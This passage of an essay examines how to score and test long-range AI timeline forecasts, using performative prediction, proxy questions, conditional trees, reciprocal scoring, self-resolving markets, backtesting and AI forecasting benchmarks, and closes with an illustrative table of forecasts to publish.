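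Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a slowdown happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when pretraining starts. The company had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a 26 October filing. The post's sceptical author accepts that there was some change to the schedule, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI also paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the autumn to tighten security and run safety tests.

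A forecaster whose prediction for 2028 proves wrong could add up such pauses and say that the condition had failed. To prevent this, forecasters could define a substantial slowdown in advance, for example as one that would postpone SAR by more than three months according to an agreed model. The forecast would then also depend on the model, but nobody could choose the threshold after seeing the result.

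### Forecasts that change what they predict

The AI Futures Project is also trying to prevent the future it predicts. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. *AI 2027* had already reached Vice President JD Vance. If warnings of an early date lead governments to delay superintelligence, the forecast will miss its date because the warnings worked.

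Researchers call a forecast performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event. Proper scoring rules are normally guaranteed to reward honesty, but the guarantee assumes that forecasts aren't performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that it generally fails for performative forecasts. They treat a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that the forecaster still believes the stated probability after accounting for the effect of publishing it.

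Suppose TED-AI would have a 40% chance of arriving by some date if a trusted forecaster published a probability of zero. Every ten points of published probability make companies cautious enough to cut the chance by four points. Publishing a probability p therefore leaves a chance of

0.4 − 0.4p

The fixed point is 29%, because publishing 29% leaves a chance of 29%. Its expected Brier score is 0.204. But if the forecaster publishes 33%, the chance falls to 27% and the expected score improves to 0.200. Exaggerating improves the score slightly because it makes the event less likely, and unlikely events are easier to score well on.

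Forecasts might also attract investment and bring the date closer. If the chance starts at 20% and rises by four points for every ten points of published probability, the fixed point is now 33%, with an expected score of 0.222. The forecaster gets the best expected score, 0.200, by publishing 0%, even though they would then believe the chance was 20%.

In both examples, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the forecaster's real belief equals the strength of the influence (0.4) times the published figure's distance from 50%. This matches the upper limit that Oesterheld and colleagues derive for the Brier score. They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and random kinds of influence. Across 948 runs, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the forecaster's belief averaged 0.10, which they consider substantial.

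When a forecast affects the outcome, several forecasts can also be correct. In one example, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points, meaning the probabilities that remain accurate after readers react to them, are 10%, 60% and 90%, so the newspaper would be correct to publish any of the three. Something similar could happen with AI if companies race because they all expect their rivals to succeed soon.

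For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. But the reward for accuracy would have to vary absurdly, perhaps from a few cents near one probability to millions of dollars near another. No proper scoring rule can do this in general when there are more than two possible outcomes, as in a timeline that gives each year a separate probability. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events. Using a model that includes audits, Chan proposes a simple class of rules to discourage this.

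For AI dates, the effect is probably small so far. If a forecaster's influence were 0.01 instead of 0.4, the best-scoring forecast would differ from their belief by at most half a percentage point. Even a six-week training delay at a leading company seems to have moved the date by only days. A treaty that postponed superintelligence to 2040 would have a much larger effect.

One solution is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) use the example of Covid-19 in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. No single forecast can be right if predicting many cases always leads to social distancing, which prevents them, and predicting few cases leads to no distancing and then many cases. But a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. Climate scientists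 do something similar when they predict temperatures for several levels of pollution.

There is good reason to include the condition in a forecast such as "SAR in 2027 if nobody slows down". But if governments do slow development, nobody will ever see whether SAR would otherwise have arrived in 2027.

The method also works only if the condition captures the forecast's whole effect and nothing else influences both the condition and the outcome. The speed of AI progress probably influences both. Suppose there are 100 possible histories, 50 with fast progress and 50 with slow progress. If nobody intervened, TED-AI would arrive before 2028 in 45 of the fast histories and five of the slow ones, or 50% overall. Now suppose that alarmed governments slow development in 30 of the fast histories and none of the slow ones. The histories without a slowdown are then 20 fast ones with 18 arrivals and 50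 slow ones with five arrivals, so TED-AI arrives before 2028 in 23 of 70, or 33%.

A forecaster who correctly said "50% if everyone leaves development alone" would look overconfident, because governments are most likely to step in when the forecaster is about to be proved right. Louder warnings lead to more interventions, which exclude more of the fast histories from the test. So "assuming no slowdown" can mean either that nobody happens to slow development, which gives 33% in this example, or that something prevents them from slowing it, which gives 50%.

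### Is an untestable probability worth anything?

A critic could reasonably say that a probability nobody can check for decades is just an opinion, and that writing it as 43% makes it look like a measurement. If the forecaster can also revise it every quarter and void it after a slowdown, it is unclear what they have committed to. The record of past forecasts is little help either, because of the obstacles Muehlhauser describes, such as missing baselines.

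The critic is right that such a number deserves much less trust than a weather forecast, but people still have to make decisions that depend on the date. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now on preparations that will save it $20 billion if an agentic phase begins within 20 years. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 5%. A minister who refuses to estimate the chance and keeps the money is acting as if the chance were below 5%.

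A forecaster with a hazard rate of 2% a year gives the phase a 33% chance of beginning within 20 years, and one with a rate of 5% gives it 64%. Both would recommend spending the $1 billion, so the government doesn't need to know which of them is right. If the preparations cost $10 billion, the break-even chance would be 50%, and only the second forecaster would recommend spending it. If the government waited ten years and nothing happened, the Bayes factor in favour of the lower rate would be only 1.4, and half of the 20 years would be over.

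Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take a similar approach to AI that automates AI research. Despite what they call substantial uncertainty, they want the United States to prepare now for a possible slowdown, and to choose policies that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be exaggerated. This makes sense when such policies exist. It is much less useful for deciding on measures that could do more harm, such as halting frontier AI development for years, where the difference between 33% and 64% could matter a great deal.

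If a number has no argument behind it, the critic can fairly reply that someone could put in any other number, including 0.1%, and reach the opposite conclusion. But a timeline usually depends on claims that people can check much earlier. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 because four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing power for each answer, and better software for running agents. By October 2026, more than three years before 2030, he could see that all four were still working and that AI had already exceeded the capabilities he had projected for the end of that year.

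These checks barely test a date that depends mainly on how slowly employers hand work over to AI, because Todd's four drivers concern capability rather than adoption.

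## What can be tested before the outcome is known?

In 2026 Todd could already check part of his case for AGI by 2030, because he had named the four drivers of progress it depended on. Forecasters can also get early evidence by predicting nearer events, competing to predict one another's forecasts, looking for contradictions in their own numbers, testing a model on past data, or asking AI systems that have done well on short-term questions. All of these methods test something other than the distant date, so their value depends on how closely what they test is linked to that date.

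### Proxy questions

A proxy question is one that people can settle soon and that they expect to carry information about a distant one. To find one for the agentic phase, people with different expectations can write down probabilities for the same near-term events and look for large differences. Suppose one view says that the phase will begin by the end of 2036, another says later or never, and an observer gives each view a 50% chance. The events and probabilities in this table are invented:

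| Event | Near view | Far view | Near view's chance if it happens | If it doesn't | Share of possible information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do at least 5% of the tasks in the 2028 survey | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% | 17% |
| The task time horizon at least doubles by the end of 2027 | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% | 3% |
| A large country gives most of its government office work to agents by 2028 | 4% | 0.5% | 89% | 49% | 1% |

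The survey is the one in the working definition's resolution criteria. If agents reach 5%, the odds for the near view rise from 1:1 to 60:20, a probability of 75%. If they don't, the odds fall to 40:80, a probability of 33%.

The last column gives the average squared change in the observer's probability, weighted by the chance of each result. For the survey question that is 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.6 × 0.167², or 0.042. Learning which view is right would score 0.25, so the question offers about a sixth of the possible information. The government event would be nearly decisive, but it almost certainly won't happen. The time horizon will probably double, but that is likely under both views.

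Six or seven questions as informative as the first would, on average, favour the correct view by a factor of 10, if their answers were independent. In the earlier comparison of a 2% and a 5% yearly chance, reaching that factor took 74 years without an agentic phase. But the answers to real questions would not be independent, because one good year for agents could settle several at once. The 60% and 20% are also untested judgements. A government subsidy might push agents past 5% in 2028 without making an agentic phase by 2036 any more likely, and the observer would then move to 75% without good reason.

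The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a partial remedy from Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, which is to write clusters of questions whose answers give early signs of which imagined future is emerging. A single odd result then matters less, as long as the questions cover different causes, such as chip supply, reliability, regulation and employers' habits.

### Conditional trees

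In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative questions more systematically. Their distant question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the probability of that outcome, then named events that would change their estimate substantially. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. For some events, this probability assumed that an earlier event had happened, so the answers formed a branching tree.

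The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or did not happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate how much each question could be expected to change a forecaster's mind, as a percentage of the most any question could change it.

One of the best questions asked whether AI systems would cause serious administrative harm by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. It scored 3.55%, compared with 0.28% for the best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions due by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

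However, nine times a very small number is still small. The ranking also relies on forecasters' accounts of how they would change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether they do. Anyone can now answer some of the questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series that closes in July 2100.

Trees can also help people understand each other's forecasts. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the structure of someone else's reasoning and putting in your own probabilities to see what forecast results. Two people who get different dates from the same tree can find the branch that caused the difference.

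### An eight-week argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions that would settle a real dispute about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

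Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the worried participants read, debated and searched for events, mostly due by 2030, that would change their views on the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the dispute. The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

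One of the best questions they found should close about 5% of the gap when its answer is known in 2030. For the median pair of participants, that is 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. If the effects of equally good questions added up, it would take 19 of them to close the gap.

Two people can disagree enormously about 2100 because of one event due in 2030, if one thinks it almost certain and the other almost impossible. The institute suggests that people who disagree this much probably have no single question that would settle the matter, because otherwise they would already disagree less, but that isn't true in general. These participants, however, don't seem to have had such an event.

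Much of their disagreement was about what would happen after AI became very capable. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Progress in AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were mostly poor tests of their dispute.

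People who disagree about when an agentic phase will start might find it easier to test their forecasts early, since the working definition describes a gradual change that surveys can track from the beginning. But if their disagreement depends on a stage that nobody will observe before the 2040s, they might have to wait until then to test it.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) argues that tournament organisers should also score people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, because ordinary tournaments give feedback too slowly on existential threats.

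In reciprocal scoring, organisers put skilled forecasters into separate teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median. Forecasters can't see the other team's answers, but they know its members are good, so their best strategy should be to work out the truth and report it.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea on ten questions about matters such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, all due within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. Prizes went to the most accurate forecasters in the first group, to those who best matched a panel of superforecasters in the second, and to people chosen at random in the third. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the first two groups had almost identical medians (−0.53 and −0.52), and the third did worse (−0.34). On another measure, which used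 each person's whole range of estimates, the second group was slightly less accurate than the first.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this was an easy version of the task, because participants could assume the panel knew much more than they did. The panel's superforecasters were also competing to predict real outcomes accurately. No panel on the agentic phase could have that incentive for decades.

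In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method to estimate how many lives various policies would save from Covid-19 in the United States, a question nobody can settle. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters ranked 13 policies and policy bundles in very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. They also predicted total deaths, which could later be checked. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020, when about 379,000 people died, and 110,000 for 2021, when about 317,000 had died by the end of September. The method could not have exposed this error, because a forecaster who matched a mistaken median would have received a perfect score.

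Scoring forecasters by how closely they match another team's median can discourage them from correcting an error. Suppose everyone on the other team puts the chance of an agentic phase by 2046 at 30%, and you have good private reasons to believe 60%. If the penalty is the squared distance from their median, you get a penalty of 0.09 for reporting your real belief and none for reporting 30%. Large teams that share information freely reduce this problem, because the other team will probably find the same evidence. They help less when both teams have read the same mistake in the same source.

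### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay traders even if the outcome is never known. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter a probability. After each entry the market closes with a small fixed chance, say 2%, so nobody knows who will be last. The last trader's probability is used in place of the outcome. The others earn money if they moved the forecast towards it, except for the final few, who get a flat fee.

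The flat fee prevents traders from gaining by misleading the next trader. Suppose the market stands at 50%, and a trader who believes 49% enters 99%. A next trader who knows very little will trust this figure and also enter about 99%. If that trader is also the last, lying cuts the first trader's penalty from 0.69 to 0.06. When enough well-informed traders come in between, their information outweighs the lie. The fee ensures that the market never scores anyone against a trader who came soon after them.

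Srinivasan and colleagues prove that no trader can gain by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that traders reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs and have separate information with independent errors. The last assumption is doubtful for AI timelines because many forecasters rely on the same few reports.

Suppose the market stands at 50%, and every trader has read the same mistaken report and now believes 80%. The first trader enters 80%, the last one agrees, and the first earns

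0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

In an ordinary market with the same payment rule, the first trader would lose 0.92 when the event failed to happen.

Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to future work. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a related design in which traders can also submit evidence, but notes that the usual guarantees of honesty don't straightforwardly apply when the same people both trade and check the evidence. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of scoring without outcomes and could not yet recommend any for practical use, because the evidence is sparse and weak. In one experiment, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, while people paid a fixed wage were more truthful.

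### Consistency checks

Some forecasting errors are visible immediately. A forecaster who gives the agentic phase a 40% chance of beginning by 2036 and a 30% chance by 2046 must be wrong about at least one of them, because the second period includes the first. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such contradictions to test AI systems when nobody can check whether their answers are correct, and found some in GPT-4's forecasts.

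Removing a contradiction can improve a forecast whatever happens. If someone says that an event is 70% likely to happen and 50% likely not to, their combined Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.34 if the event happens and 0.74 if it doesn't. Lowering the figures to 60% and 40%, which add up to 100%, gives 0.32 and 0.72. The score improves by 0.02 either way, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the world.

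These checks would catch the AI researchers who expected every occupation to be automated decades after machines could do every task. They also take little effort, so a forecaster has little excuse for skipping them. But someone who puts the chance of an agentic phase at 1% by 2036 and 2% by 2046 would pass, as would someone who says 98% and 99%, even though at least one of these forecasts is very bad.

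### Backtesting

A forecaster can backtest a timeline model by giving it only the data up to some earlier year and scoring its predictions for the years since. Hanson did this with data ending in 1900.

The main danger is that whoever designs the test already knows the result. Suppose someone in late 2026 tests the task time horizon on data up to the spring of 2025. The best model then was o3, with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, which suggests an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes. A year later, the 80% horizon would be 72 minutes if it doubled every seven months, or 176 minutes if it doubled every four. METR's measurement for the Mythos preview, released about a year after o3, was 186 minutes.

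The four-month version does very well in the backtest because its designer picked the doubling time after seeing what happened in 2026. The designer need not have been dishonest, since the arguments for a faster trend seem stronger to someone who knows that it continued. Trying many versions makes the problem worse. If each of 20 useless models has an independent 10% chance of passing a backtest by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 88%.

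Hindsight also affects what people choose to measure. METR introduced the time horizon in 2025 and then calculated it for models as old as GPT-2, so nobody was extrapolating it in 2019. A backtest can check only the trend. No past year contains an agentic phase, so old data can't show whether a forecaster has chosen the right threshold, even though that choice can move the forecast date by years.

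Forecasters can avoid most of the hindsight by fixing a model and waiting for new data. The AI Futures Model was tested this way in November 2026, when METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was higher than almost all of the model's runs had predicted. That failure was more informative than a successful backtest would have been. Testing Davidson's method on the technologies that people expected in 1920, as he suggests, would also help, because one set of rules would have to work for many cases.

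### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-run events about as well as skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test made up of questions about events that have not yet happened, so models can't have seen the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, some of the questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found that the differences between several models and superforecasters were small enough to be due to chance.

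Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that a model could do quite well on market questions by copying the current market price. Forecasters are given this price, and none of the 527 that ForecastBench had tested by August reliably beat it.

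But the results of contests with fresh human forecasts are consistent with ForecastBench. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, treats such wins as exhibition results and notes that the systems still sometimes misapply probability.

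This success is weak evidence of skill at forecasting dates decades away. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. A system that reads hundreds of documents in minutes has a large advantage when the documents contain most of the answer, as they often do for an election next month.

Conditional questions, which proxies and trees depend on, are harder. Astral Codex Ten spoke with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute and reports that, about a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The staff thought the systems had since improved but were still behind superforecasters. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study questions of cause and effect. In the game, unlike in history, researchers can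 go back to a saved point, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

AI forecasters have also shared human forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a forecast from the summer of 2026, in which the best humans and AI systems gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Telling a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't fix this, because the system raises all its AI-related numbers without working out what fast progress would imply.

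In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two AI systems estimated how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One said 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but reciprocal scoring would reward it even if all three were wrong. The first system based its answer on how hard the goal would be without help from transformative AI. If the other two also left out the possibility of such help, all three made the same mistake on the point that matters most here.

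### A forecaster that knows only the past

AI allows one experiment that is impossible with people. A laboratory could train a model only on text written before 2006, ask it thousands of questions about 2015 and score the answers the same day. It could repeat this with other cut-off years and measure how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon grows.

Companies already do something similar by giving their systems snapshots of old data, but the underlying models have usually learned about later events. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims of superhuman accuracy based on such tests because information about the outcomes so often leaks in. Training a new model from scratch on only the old data would remove the largest leak, but others would remain, such as web pages edited after their stated date.

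The questions can also reveal information about the future. Asking a model with a 2005 cut-off whether ride-hailing apps will ruin taxi firms by 2015 tells it that such apps will exist. The safest questions are ones that people wrote down at the time. For example, researchers could use a model with a 1967 cut-off to estimate probabilities for Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, which would provide the comparison that their record lacks. But much less digital text exists from before 1967 than from today, so the model might forecast badly only because it had too little text to learn from.

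Such a model could therefore be a fair test of decade-long forecasting, and probably the best one available without a long wait. It would be less useful for testing forecasts of an agentic phase, because even thousands of good forecasts about ordinary change would not show how well the same method handles a change with no close precedent.

### What to publish today

Forecasters can make later scoring much easier by publishing more than a median date. This invented forecast from December 2026 uses the working definition and its resolution criteria:

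| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agentic phase begins by the end of 2031 | 10% |
| It begins by the end of 2036 | 30% |
| It begins by the end of 2046 | 55% |
| Agents do at least 5% of the tasks in the 2028 survey | 40% |
| The phase begins by the end of 2036, if they do | 48% |
| The phase begins by the end of 2036, if they don't | 18% |
| A law stops the largest US training runs for at least three months before 2029 | 15% |
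| The phase begins by the end of 2036, if that happens | 19% |
| The phase begins by the end of 2036, if it doesn't | 32% |

The conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition, must average to the unconditional 30% in the second row. The two that depend on the survey do, since 0.4 × 48% + 0.6 × 18% = 30%, and so do the two that depend on the law. The forecaster keeps the unconditional 30% as the headline so that a new law can't void the whole forecast.

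Along with the table, the forecaster should publish the data and code behind any model used, and leave both unchanged. Each update should be dated and published alongside the old versions, so that a scorer can weight each version by how long it was current. It also helps to name the scorer and the scoring rule in advance, and to disclose any financial or reputational stake in the answer. Someone who disagrees should fill in the same table, because a score means little without another to compare it with.

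The first results would arrive in early 2029, with the 2028 survey. Readers could then score both forecasters on the 5% question and check whether the first had moved to 48% or 18%, as promised, or had a good reason for choosing another number.
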